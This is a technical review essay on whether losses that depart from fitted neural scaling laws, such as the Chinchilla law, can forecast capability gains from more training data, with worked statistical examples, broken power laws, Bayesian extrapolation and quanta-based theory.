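# Whether departures from fitted scaling laws forecast capability gains from more training data

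## What the claim says and what would make it true

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts how well a neural network will perform from its size and the amount of its training data. Researchers fit the formula to the results of many small training runs, then use it to predict the result of a run too expensive to repeat. The predictions are good enough that developers of language models plan their largest runs around them. Still, a result sometimes differs from the prediction by more than chance would explain. One conjecture is that when a model that is short of data does better or worse than predicted, it may be close to acquiring an ability that more data would bring out. No published study appears to test that whole conjecture, and part of the difficulty is stating it precisely enough to test.

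### Loss, parameters and tokens

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token of a text, given the text so far. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, which are called its parameters. The loss, measured in nats, is the average over many tokens of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2.0 nats means that the correct token typically received a probability of about 14%.

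The most widely used scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the law is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss floor, the unpredictability of the text itself, which would remain even with unlimited data and an unlimited model. A/N^α is the loss added because the model is too small to represent all the patterns in the text. B/D^β is the loss added because the model has seen too little text to learn them. Hoffmann and colleagues derived this form by splitting the loss into the error of an ideal predictor, the extra error of the best possible model of size N, and the error added by training that model for only a single pass over D tokens. Based on simple theory, they looked for exponents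 near one half, but the fit gave 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. The law assumes that no token is repeated, so it needs further terms to cover training on repeated data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and found that the original fitting routine had stopped too early. Their corrected version is

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

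### When data is the limit

The table applies the corrected formula to three historical models and one invented case to show what each lacks most. GPT-3 is a 2020 OpenAI model, Gopher is a 2021 DeepMind model, and Chinchilla is the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to check their law. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so doubling the parameters and doubling the data take about the same amount of compute.

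| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Fall in loss from doubling N | Fall in loss from doubling D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.059 | 0.132 | 0.013 | 0.030 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
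| Invented small model | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1,000 | 0.357 | 0.085 | 0.077 | 0.019 |

For GPT-3 and Gopher, the data term is more than twice the size term, and doubling the data lowers the predicted loss more than twice as much as doubling the parameters. Enlarging Gopher without limit, on the same 300 billion tokens, would lower its predicted loss by only 0.05. Such training is data-limited, meaning that fresh data would lower the loss more than extra parameters or extra passes over the same data would. The invented small model has seen so much text that it is limited by its size instead, and Chinchilla is at the balance point.

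That balance point gives the rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the rule holds despite an ambiguity of up to 15.2% in how the original study counted parameters. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss at a fixed training budget.

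GPT-3 and Gopher were short of data because their developers spent compute on model size, not because text had run out. Today, text itself is often scarce. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, argue that compute is growing faster than the supply of high-quality text, most acutely in mathematics, code and low-resource languages. Training is instead compute-limited when fresh text is plentiful and the compute budget limits how much of it a model can see.

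### Departures from the curve

A departure is the measured loss minus the loss that the fitted curve predicts, when the difference exceeds noise and fitting error. A negative departure, with the loss below the curve, best supports the conjecture because it means that the model learned more from its data than expected from the smaller runs. A positive departure has more ordinary explanations, such as a badly chosen training setting or repeated text, but it could also mean that the model is slow to learn something it will later learn quickly. Because someone could interpret either sign as a forecast of progress, a fair test has to specify in advance which sign counts.

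Positive departures occur where data is scarcest. In the data that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed, five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter had much higher losses than models with similar compute, by up to 70%. They could not explain the high losses and left the five runs out of their main fit.

The shape of a departure matters as well as its sign. Suppose a model trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, has a loss 0.010 below the curve. If this is a one-off offset, equivalent to a smaller B, the data term is about 8% lower than predicted at that dataset size and every larger one, and with ten times the data the advantage shrinks to 0.004. If instead the slope changes at that point, with the exponent rising from 0.37 to 0.45, for example, the departure starts at zero and reaches about 18% of the data term at ten times the data and 32% at a hundred times. A change of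 slope therefore helps to forecast the return on further data, while an offset helps little. Telling them apart requires measurements at several dataset sizes.

Even a change of slope can come from how parameters are counted. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately miscounted the parameters of the original models. Multiplying every count by the same factor shifted A but barely changed the exponent, producing a pure offset. Adding or subtracting a constant, as happens when one researcher counts the parameters of the vocabulary table and another does not, moved the fitted exponent from 0.199 to 0.481 across the range they tried.

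Training settings also change the fitted coefficients. Weight decay is a routine setting that pulls parameters toward zero during training. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 1.0, the fitted floor rose from 1.84 to 2.05 and the data exponent from 0.43 to 0.53. The coefficients also depend on the type of text. For program code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports a floor of 0.22 and a data exponent of 0.30.

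A departure is measured from a particular curve. For a run of Chinchilla's size and data, the original coefficients of Hoffmann and colleagues predict a loss of 1.92, and the corrected ones predict 1.97. A measured loss of 1.95 would lie above the first curve and below the second. The gap between the two predictions is about three times the reduction in loss that doubling the data would bring. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) cautions that the formula itself often fits significantly worse than other methods and lacks theoretical support. On the code data, a more flexible formula fitted slightly better and had a loss floor of zero.

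### Three horizontal axes

Plots of loss or ability against "scale" put one of three quantities on the horizontal axis, and evidence about one transfers poorly to the others.

The conjecture is about how the results of finished training runs change with dataset size. To plot this curve, an experimenter trains the same model from scratch on, for example, 10, 20 and 40 billion tokens, and compares the results once every run has finished. This method takes a lot of compute because each point on the curve requires a full run.

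Counting tokens seen within one run takes far less compute than training a separate model on each amount of data, since a single run yields a whole curve. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) does this with Pythia, a suite of eight public models, and finds that the part of the loss that depends on training time falls roughly as one over the cube root of that time. But a model halfway through a run differs from a model that has finished training on half the data. Developers normally lower the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, as a run nears its end, and much of the final improvement in loss depends on this. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the losses partway through a run scheduled for 130 billion tokens are higher than a run planned for a shorter length would have reached. They think that treating the two as equal contributed to earlier advice to grow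 models faster than datasets. Mid-run losses should therefore show a positive departure from a curve for finished runs, and that departure should close as the learning rate falls, regardless of what the model has learned.

Most of the famous examples of sudden ability come from comparing models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, plotted abilities against training compute and parameter count. They left out dataset size because many model families used the same number of training examples for every model size. The Pythia models were also all trained for the same 143,000 steps. Such a family shows how ability changes with model size when the data stays the same. Some abilities may need the larger model. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with many sequential reasoning steps might require a network with at least a proportional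 number of layers, which more data would not add.

Only a comparison of finished runs trained on different amounts of data tests the conjecture directly. Curves within a single run can still show whether any warning sign precedes an ability, and curves across model sizes can show whether sudden gains occur at all.

### Why loss and ability can part company

The conjecture links a fall in average loss to a capability gain, meaning better performance on a named task, but the two are only loosely related. The best-known account of this is by Wei and colleagues, who call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved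 sharply, although overall loss fell smoothly over the same range of sizes. The examples are now dated, but the definition is still in use, and later researchers have extended it to abilities that appear abruptly during a single training run.

Averaging is one reason for the gap. Suppose that a skill matters for one token in a thousand, and that learning it cuts the loss on those tokens by 2 nats. The average loss then falls by only 0.002, whereas doubling GPT-3's data would have cut it by 0.030. A useful ability could therefore appear without a departure from the fitted law large enough to measure.

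Scoring can also make gains look sudden. If a task gives credit only when all ten tokens of an answer are correct, a model that gets each token right half the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores 11%, and at 95% it scores 60%. Wei and colleagues checked six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were close to random. They considered scoring an incomplete explanation because sudden gains also appear on classification tasks. Researchers still disagree about how much of emergence is due to the metric.

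*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes the difficulty of forecasting sudden abilities to smaller models all appearing to perform alike, which leaves a forecaster no trend to extrapolate. The conjecture is attractive because the loss does change while performance looks flat, so it could in principle contain a signal.

### The claim in testable form

The conjecture can now be put as a claim that evidence could refute: a departure measured at data size D raises the probability of a gain on a named task at some larger size kD, beyond what the fitted curve and the base rate already predict. In symbols,

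P(gain at kD | curve, base rate, departure at D) > P(gain at kD | curve, base rate)

The final condition matters most, because more data usually helps anyway. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, over 7 percentage points better than Gopher. The comparison is not a pure test of data, since Chinchilla also used a different optimizer. Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted from their fitted laws, without using any departure from them, that the smaller model with more data would be better. Someone who simply predicted improvement would also have been right, so a departure is useful only if it makes such predictions more accurate.

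The task has to be named beforehand as well. With 200 tests to choose from, some score will jump after almost any departure.

For the claim to be true, the ability must depend on whatever moves the loss off the curve, and the departure must be visible before the ability is. A departure doesn't meet these conditions if it is caused by a weight-decay setting, which is not something the ability depends on, or if it appears only as the ability emerges, which is too late to forecast it.

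Even if the claim is true, its usefulness also depends on the warning's lead and on how often it is a false alarm. The lead is how far the warning comes before the capability gain, measured in training steps or as a multiple of the data. A false alarm is a warning that no capability gain follows. Measuring how often false alarms occur requires runs in which the ability never appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a preprint on small models, separates runs that ended too soon from runs built so that the ability could not form. Comparisons across dataset sizes can also stop too soon. If a warning at D is followed by no gain by 4D but a clear gain at 10D, it is a false alarm for k = 4 and a success for k = 10, so the forecaster has to choose k before seeing the larger runs.

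## How a departure is detected

A gap between a measured loss and a fitted curve counts as a departure only if it is larger than the random variation between training runs and the error in the curve combined. Repeating the runs is enough to measure the variation. The error in the curve is harder to estimate, mainly because the loss floor is uncertain. Ignoring this error can make an ordinary result look like a departure.

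### The procedure

The test fits a curve to small datasets and checks it on larger ones:

1. Choose one model size and at least five dataset sizes, each a constant multiple of the one before. The model must be large enough to stay short of data throughout. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a series ending at 16 billion tokens needs a model with more than about 800 million parameters.
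2. Train several models from scratch at each dataset size, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. Let every run finish its own learning-rate schedule. The standard deviation of the final losses at one size is the seed noise.
3. Fit the scaling law to the smaller sizes only.
4. Predict the loss at the larger, held-out sizes, and record the predictions before looking at the results.
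5. Subtract each prediction from the measured loss to get the residual, and divide it by the combined uncertainty:

z = (measured loss − predicted loss) / √(s²/m + u²)

Here s is the seed noise, m is the number of runs at the held-out size, and u is the standard error of the prediction. A z of −3 means the loss is three standard deviations below the curve.

Because the model size is fixed, the size term in the law of Hoffmann and colleagues is constant and can be added to the floor. The curve to fit is therefore a constant plus B/D^β, where the constant is the loss this model would reach with unlimited data.

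*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends checking a fit with held-out sizes and repeated seeds before using it to allocate a larger budget. A couple of repeats at one size are not enough, because a standard deviation calculated from three runs is itself uncertain by about half. Pooling three runs at each of five sizes reduces that uncertainty to about 22%, provided the noise is similar at every size.

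### A worked example

Suppose that an experimenter trains one model at each of 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion tokens, and that the four losses fall exactly on the curve

L(D) = 2.0 + 1.5 (D / 1 billion)^−0.3

The curve predicts a loss of 2.653 at 16 billion tokens. The measured loss is 2.645, which is 0.008 lower. Seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.003, so the gap is 2.7 standard deviations. If seed noise were the only source of error, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

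But the floor of 2.0 is only an estimate. If the floor is really 1.9, a curve through the losses at 1 and 8 billion tokens is

L(D) = 1.9 + 1.6 (D / 1 billion)^−0.2746

This curve predicts 2.647 at 16 billion tokens, which removes most of the departure. The table compares the two curves, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Tokens | Loss with floor 2.0 | Loss with floor 1.9 | Difference |
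|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.500 | 3.500 | 0 |
| 2 billion | 3.218 | 3.223 | +0.004 |
| 4 billion | 2.990 | 2.993 | +0.004 |
| 8 billion | 2.804 | 2.804 | 0 |
| 16 billion | 2.653 | 2.647 | −0.006 |
| 32 billion | 2.530 | 2.518 | −0.013 |

At 2 and 4 billion tokens the curves differ by only 0.004, which is 1.2 to 1.4 times the seed noise, so single runs cannot reliably separate them. The match is even closer if the curve does not have to pass through the end points. The best-fitting curve with a floor of 1.9 misses each of the four losses by less than 0.0025, and it predicts the measured value of 2.645 at 16 billion tokens, so there is no departure from that curve.

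The four losses limit how far the floor can move. A curve with no floor through the same end points predicts 2.604, so the measured loss would lie well above it and the departure would change sign. But that curve misses the loss at 2 billion tokens by 0.032, about ten times the seed noise, so the experimenter can reject it. Its exponent is also only 0.11, compared with 0.3 for the original curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* warns that the same distortion occurs in practice, and that leaving out the floor can easily make a fitted exponent less than half its proper value.

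Standard least-squares theory gives an error bar that includes the uncertainty in the curve:

| Sources of error included | Standard deviation | Size of the 0.008 gap |
|---|---|---|
| Seed noise at 16 billion tokens | 0.0030 | 2.7 standard deviations |
| Seed noise, plus fitting error if the floor is known to be 2.0 | 0.0040 | 2.0 standard deviations |
| Seed noise, plus fitting error if the floor is also fitted | 0.0073 | 1.1 standard deviations |

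A result that looks significant is therefore unremarkable. If the average losses stayed the same, the experimenter would need about eight runs at each of the five sizes, or 40 in total, for the gap to reach three standard deviations.

Measuring the exponent more precisely would not help much without a better estimate of the floor. Kirkley (2026), in *Detectability limits of scaling laws*, derived the smallest difference in exponent that any method can detect, given the noise and the range of sizes. The power laws he studied, for cities and mammals, have no floor. If the floor in the example were known, his formula would put the limit at about 0.004. But moving the floor from 2.0 to 1.9 changes the fitted exponent by 0.025, about seven times as much.

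### Other curves that fit equally well

The standard fitting method, also from Hoffmann and colleagues, starts an optimizer from a grid of initial guesses for the law's five constants and keeps only the best result, so it does not show how much the other fits differed. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other curves that fitted four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard one. They extrapolated the curves they found to 300 times the largest training compute. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

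Some of this disagreement came from poor optimization, since the standard curves' fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. But better optimization does not always remove the disagreement. In a synthetic example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still disagreed by a factor of 74.6.

Mlodozeniec and Frei propose reporting the whole range of predictions instead. Their algorithm divides the possible values of the constants into boxes, calculates the lowest fitting error each box could contain, and discards the boxes where even that error is too high. The remaining boxes give guaranteed upper and lower limits on what any near-optimal curve predicts at a larger size. A cautious experimenter could require a departure to fall outside these limits by more than seed noise would explain. The 1% tolerance is chosen and has no fixed relation to seed noise, so the limits are not a confidence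 interval. A factor of 300 in compute is also a far longer extrapolation than the single doubling in the worked example.

Differing estimates of the floor explain much of the disagreement. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared independent fits, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near the data but diverged farther from it because their floor estimates varied widely. In the same experiments, extrapolation across one order of magnitude succeeded.

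*Skaling* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by fitting differences between losses. It pairs each run with a larger run that has a lower loss and subtracts one loss from the other, which cancels the floor. It then estimates the floor from the loss that the rest of the curve doesn't account for. On two collections of training runs, this reduced the error of the standard law's longest extrapolations from 2.46% to 0.79% and from 5.17% to 3.67%. The improvement is useful, but subtraction adds no information. In the worked example, the experimenter would still have to distinguish a fall in loss of 0.282 between 1 and 2 billion tokens from a fall of 0.277, when the noise in the measured fall is about 0.004.

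A held-out size close to the fitted sizes limits the error, but it also minimizes any departure caused by a change of slope.

### Typical errors

The worked example assumes an experiment with very little noise. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) collected data on 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. When they predicted the loss of the largest model in each family from the losses of the smaller ones, the best error they typically obtained was about 4%. They also cite reports that retraining the same architecture from a different random start can change results by up to 3.5%.

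An error of 4% is much too large for detecting departures. On a loss of 2.65 it is about 0.1, or 13 times the gap in the worked example. Choshen and colleagues consider a 4% error good enough for most purposes because they found no widely adopted change to model design that was justified by a smaller difference.

The 4% comes from many model families from different organizations, and from extrapolating mostly in model size. Errors can be smaller within a single well-controlled series. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) trained 29 models for each of four versions of a looped language model, which passes text through the same layers repeatedly. With a separate scaling law for each version, the largest residual was below 0.007, while a single law for all 116 runs left residuals as large as 0.036. The residuals below 0.007 suggest that seed noise of a few thousandths is realistic, although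 residuals on the runs used for fitting are normally smaller than errors on held-out runs.

Some of the advice from Choshen and colleagues suits forecasting better than this test. They recommend using a limited budget to train models of different sizes instead of repeating the same run, and suggest at least five models. That gives a better curve, but when one run has an unusually low loss, only repeating it can show whether the result was luck. They tried to identify such runs by cross-validation, leaving out each run in turn and predicting it from the others, but this failed.

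They also found that losses recorded partway through training made their fits considerably more accurate, except for losses from the start of training. For two model families, OPT and Pythia, the error was above 15% when the fit used all the measurements and between 4% and 10% when it excluded those from the first 10 billion tokens. Mid-run losses provide more data for little extra compute if the goal is to be within a few percent. They are unsuitable for finding a departure of 0.3%, because the learning rate's effect on them could be larger than that.

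### Patterns in the residuals

It is hard to tell what caused a single residual, but the order of several residuals can show whether the formula is wrong. According to *Predictable Scale* (2025), the residuals of a good fit should behave like white noise as model size and dataset size change. Knowing the dataset size should therefore not help anyone guess whether the next residual will be positive or negative.

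In the worked example, if the true floor is 2.0 and the experimenter assumes 1.9, the residuals of the best fit at 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion tokens are +0.0016, −0.0023, −0.0015 and +0.0023. They are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, so the measured losses bend more than the fitted curve. Each residual is smaller than the seed noise, and four points are too few to rule out coincidence. The same pattern across more dataset sizes and repeated runs would be good evidence that the fitted curve has the wrong shape.

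The simplest check is to plot the residuals against the logarithm of dataset size. The lack-of-fit test is a formal version that compares how far the average loss at each size lies from the curve with how far individual runs lie from the average for their size. If the formula is right, both distances come from seed noise alone, and their ratio, adjusted for the number of runs and constants, should be close to one. With eight dataset sizes, three runs at each and three fitted constants, a ratio above about 2.9 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The test does not need a separate estimate of the seed noise.

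McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, give a clear example of residuals revealing a missing term. They trained thousands of language models on simulated faulty hardware that randomly dropped small blocks of weights from the calculations. They used models with between 7.9 million and 930 million parameters and 17 fault rates, including zero, and trained every combination with two random seeds.

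For models trained without faults, the standard law worked. With faults, its residuals formed a clear curve when plotted against model size, even after averaging over dataset sizes and seeds. The size term in the standard law is a straight line on a logarithmic plot, so McCourt and colleagues let it bend:

ln(size term) = α0 − α1 n − α2 n², where n = ln(N / 40 million)

The standard law is the special case in which α2 is zero. With the α2 term included, the remaining residuals were about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

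They then checked whether the new term was only compensating for errors elsewhere in the formula. They refitted the law to 1,500 random resamples of the runs, and α2 varied almost independently of the other constants. They also saw the same bend in the measured losses after subtracting the data term. The evidence for α2 is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the floor, which they could not estimate from their runs and had to fix at 1.55. When they used 1.85 instead, α1 changed but the other constants stayed much the same.

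The extra term implies that faults take away a growing share of a model's useful capacity up to a certain size, and that larger models then begin to recover. A standard law would not capture the recovery. The result resembles the conjecture in that a pattern in the residuals was connected to better performance at larger scale. But the pattern was in model size, while the data term remained an ordinary power law. McCourt and colleagues also found it using runs that already included the larger models, and they have not tested whether the trend continues beyond a billion parameters.

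Training settings also caused departures in work by McCourt and colleagues. More refined tuning slightly improved the large models but introduced systematic deviations from the usual scaling laws, so they used simpler settings.

### One power law or a broken one

If the residuals show a pattern, the next step is to see whether a different formula removes it. The most relevant alternative is a curve whose slope changes. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a smoothly broken power law, which joins several power laws end to end. With a single break, and dataset size on the horizontal axis, it is

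L(D) = a + b D^(−c0) × [1 + (D/d1)^(1/f1)]^(−c1 f1)

The terms have the following roles:

- a is the floor.
- b D^(−c0) is an ordinary power law. The constant b sets its height and c0 its slope on a logarithmic plot.
- d1 is the dataset size at which the break occurs. When D is much smaller than d1, the expression in square brackets is close to 1 and has no effect.
- c1 is the change in slope. When D is much larger than d1, the square brackets and their exponent reduce to (D/d1)^(−c1), so the total slope becomes c0 + c1. A positive c1 means that the loss falls faster after the break.
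- f1 sets how gradual the break is. A small value gives a sharp corner and a large one gives a wide bend.

Each additional break adds another bracketed factor to the formula, with its own d, c and f. With no breaks, the formula is the usual power law plus a constant.

A break could also explain the worked example. If a break at 16 billion tokens raises the original curve's slope from 0.30 to 0.39, with f1 set to 0.2, the loss changes by less than 0.0005 up to 8 billion tokens. At 16 billion, it is 0.008 below the original curve, which matches the measured gap. A break therefore fits the first five sizes about as well as a lower floor does. At 32 billion tokens, however, the break would put the loss 0.032 below the original curve, compared with 0.013 for the lower floor in the table. That difference is about six times the seed noise, so training at one more size would do more to distinguish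 the two explanations than reanalyzing the existing runs.

Because the broken law is more flexible, it will nearly always fit the existing points better. It has six constants where the single power law has three. A fair comparison needs a penalty for the extra constants or a test on new points. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) used the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score for which lower is better:

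AICc = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of points, k is the number of constants, and RSS is the sum of the squared residuals. For networks trained on quantum-mechanical simulations, with losses averaged over three random starts, this score favored a broken power law for dataset size and an unbroken power law with a floor for model size. The simulations have no inherent randomness, so the loss should approach zero with enough data and a large enough model. The floor is therefore much less ambiguous than it is for language models.

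With six constants, the comparison needs at least eight dataset sizes, because the last term of the score is not meaningful with fewer. At 12 sizes, the broken law gets the better score only if its squared residuals are less than a fifth of the single power law's.

Caballero and colleagues instead hold out the largest of the points available for fitting, fit curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and choose the number of breaks that best predicts the held-out points. Of the five formulas they compared on an existing benchmark, theirs extrapolated most accurately on 69% of vision tasks and 75% of language tasks. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also uses held-out points to evaluate a later formula that handles several inputs at once.

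Neither method can find a break well beyond the largest dataset. The points before a sharp break contain almost no trace of it, as the 0.0005 in the example shows. Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit in their experiments on addition. Comparing formulas can confirm that a slope has changed, but usually only once some runs are at or past the change.

### Bayesian extrapolation

Choosing one formula and one set of constants hides how close the alternatives were. Bayesian extrapolation keeps all of them and weights each by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it fits the data. The forecast is the weighted average of their predictions:

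p(loss at D* | data) = ∫ p(loss at D* | curve) p(curve | data) d(curve)

The result is a probability distribution for the loss at the larger size D*, instead of a single number. Suppose that only two floors are possible in the worked example, 2.0 and 1.9, and that they are equally likely at first. The four losses fit the floor of 2.0 somewhat better, which raises its probability to roughly 70%. The forecast for 16 billion tokens then has 70% of its weight around 2.653 and 30% around 2.645. A measured loss of 2.645 would be unsurprising under this forecast and would make the lower floor more likely.

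A realistic forecast has to consider many more curves, including ones with breaks. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this by training a neural network on artificial scaling curves. Some curves fall smoothly, some have one to three breaks, and some rise for a while before falling again. The network takes the first part of each curve as input and learns to output a distribution for the rest. Given a real series of losses, it produces a forecast directly, without anyone having to specify the number of breaks. Lee and colleagues report better predictions and better uncertainty estimates than the earlier methods they tested, particularly with few observations.

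A wide forecast is sometimes correct. Lee and colleagues point out that a flat series of losses can mean either that the curve has reached its floor or that its main descent hasn't started yet. A single fitted curve can represent only one of these explanations, but a Bayesian forecast can assign probability to both, which shows an experimenter that more data might bring either no improvement or a large one.

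All of this depends on assumptions about which curves are plausible. When Lee and colleagues trained their network on falling curves with breaks, they always hid only part of the final segment, so the network never had to predict a break it had not yet seen. They considered such breaks too hard to predict, and thought allowing for them would make the forecasts too uncertain to be useful. A forecast made this way is a reasonable baseline for detecting a departure, because it describes what should happen if the current trend continues. But it doesn't give the probability that the trend is about to change, which would have to come from a theory of why slopes change and at what dataset size.

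## What theory predicts about the size and timing of a departure

Several theories explain why loss falls as a power law of dataset size, and they have different implications for when a departure should occur. In the simplest ones, a model acquires many small skills one after another, and a departure occurs at the same time as the ability it is supposed to forecast. In theories where skills are built from parts, a departure could come before the ability, but the most precise predictions of these theories depend on conditions that real text does not meet.

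### One pattern at a time

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, treat training data as a collection of separate patterns, such as facts, spelling rules or steps of arithmetic. The model has either learned a pattern or not. The power law in data then follows in five steps:

1. Number the patterns from the most to the least frequent, and let p_k be the share of predictions that depend on pattern k. If an unlearned pattern costs 1 nat whenever it is needed, the loss above the floor is the sum of p_k over all unlearned patterns.
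2. Assume that the frequencies follow Zipf's law, the power law that word frequencies roughly obey: p_k = k^(−r)/Z. The exponent r is greater than 1, and Z makes the frequencies add up to one.
3. A dataset of D examples contains about D p_k occurrences of pattern k. If the model needs τ occurrences to learn a pattern, the rarest one it learns is number K, for which D p_K = τ. Solving for K gives K = (D/(Zτ))^(1/r).
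4. The loss above the floor is the total frequency of the patterns beyond K, which is approximately K^(−(r−1)) / ((r−1)Z).
5. Substituting K gives L(D) − E ∝ D^(−(r−1)/r).

With r = 1.5, for example, the data exponent is one third. Ten times the data lets the model learn 4.6 times as many patterns and cuts the loss above the floor to 46% of its previous value. As long as the threshold τ is the same for every pattern, it changes the height of the curve but not its slope.

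The account goes back to *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They called the patterns quanta and conjectured that skills are discrete, that models learn them in order of usefulness, and that their frequencies follow a power law. They derived the same exponent by also assuming that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn each quantum. They derived it for a single pass over the data too, assuming that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

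The theory also covers model size, so fits to real language models provide a rough check. If every pattern takes up the same number of parameters, the parameter exponent is r − 1, and the data exponent equals the parameter exponent divided by one plus itself. The original coefficients of Hoffmann and colleagues come close to this rule, since their parameter exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, and they fitted 0.28. The corrected coefficients imply 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. This is larger than the parameter exponent, whereas under the rule the data exponent is always smaller.

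Zou and colleagues avoid the conflict by letting the number of learnable patterns grow as N^γ, more slowly than the number of parameters, N. A γ of 0.6 reconciles the corrected exponents, but this agreement is weak evidence because r and γ can both be adjusted to match a wide range of results. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* also adds a constant, by using separate exponents for a pattern's frequency and its importance.

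### A smooth curve made of jumps

In this account, a power law can fit the loss perfectly even if the gains on every task are abrupt. When the model has learned K patterns, the next one removes only about (r − 1)/K of the remaining loss above the floor. With r = 1.5 and 10,000 patterns learned, that is 0.005%, or 0.000005 nats if the remaining loss is 0.1 nats.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset of 500 tasks to show the effect. In each task, a network saw 100 bits and had to say whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The three bits differed from task to task, and the network had to learn which ones mattered from examples. Task frequencies followed a power law. As the dataset grew from 10,000 to 5 million examples, the average loss followed a smooth power law, while the networks switched from failing to solving individual tasks at fairly definite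 dataset sizes, roughly from the most frequent task to the least.

Whether language works this way is much less certain. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models and found that it dropped suddenly at one model size for some tokens, but fell at several sizes for most. They interpret the latter pattern as several quanta contributing to the same prediction. Some of the sudden drops could be noise, because they had only one run per model size. All the models also had the same amount of training data.

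They also tried to measure the frequencies directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that depended on similar parameters, treating each group as a skill. The group sizes fell with rank at a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicts from the models' losses. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but isn't a strong test of it. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and accept that a smooth process might explain the same curves more simply.

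### Why the departure comes with the gain

If the frequencies of patterns in the data follow a power law exactly, the loss does not depart from the fitted curve. A departure appears if many patterns share almost the same frequency. Until the dataset is large enough, the model learns none of them, and their contribution to the loss stays constant. The fit counts this constant as part of the loss floor, because the losses measured so far can't distinguish the two. Once the patterns have enough examples, the model learns the whole group, and the loss drops below the curve. The abilities that depend on the group appear at the same dataset size, so the departure confirms the gain but comes too late to forecast it.

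The group of patterns would have to be very large to lower the average loss noticeably. Suppose a model needs 1,000 occurrences to learn a pattern and the dataset has 20 billion tokens. The patterns it is just learning each occur once in 20 million tokens. If learning a pattern lowers the loss by 1 nat at each occurrence, the model would have to learn 400,000 of these patterns to lower the average loss by 0.02 nats.

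The speed of the drop depends on the threshold. If one occurrence is enough, the dataset must grow by a factor of 22 for the model to go from knowing 10% of the group to knowing 90%. The start of the drop could then be used to predict the rest, but the ability would grow just as gradually. With a threshold of 100, the dataset needs to grow by only 30% for the same change, and with a threshold of 1,000, by only 8%. At either of these thresholds, an experimenter who doubles the dataset each time would probably find no departure at one size and the complete drop at the next.

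Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) tested the timing in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, using five tasks of the same odd-or-even kind. They compared small two-layer networks with a simplified model they could solve exactly. Training on one task alone suggested that a network needs about 800 examples of a task to learn it. With that single number, the model predicted roughly when networks trained on all five tasks would learn each one. At the task frequencies they used, the first task should need a dataset of about 1,350 examples and the fifth about 17,700.

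In these equations a skill begins to form before it has all its examples. With n examples of a task, where n is less than 800, its strength is

1 − √(1 − n/800)

This gives 29% at 400 examples and 68% at 720, which would be a usable early signal. The signal from the real networks was weaker because they learned less than predicted from small numbers of examples and then improved more abruptly. Nam and colleagues suspect that the networks treated a few examples of a rare task as noise in the common tasks.

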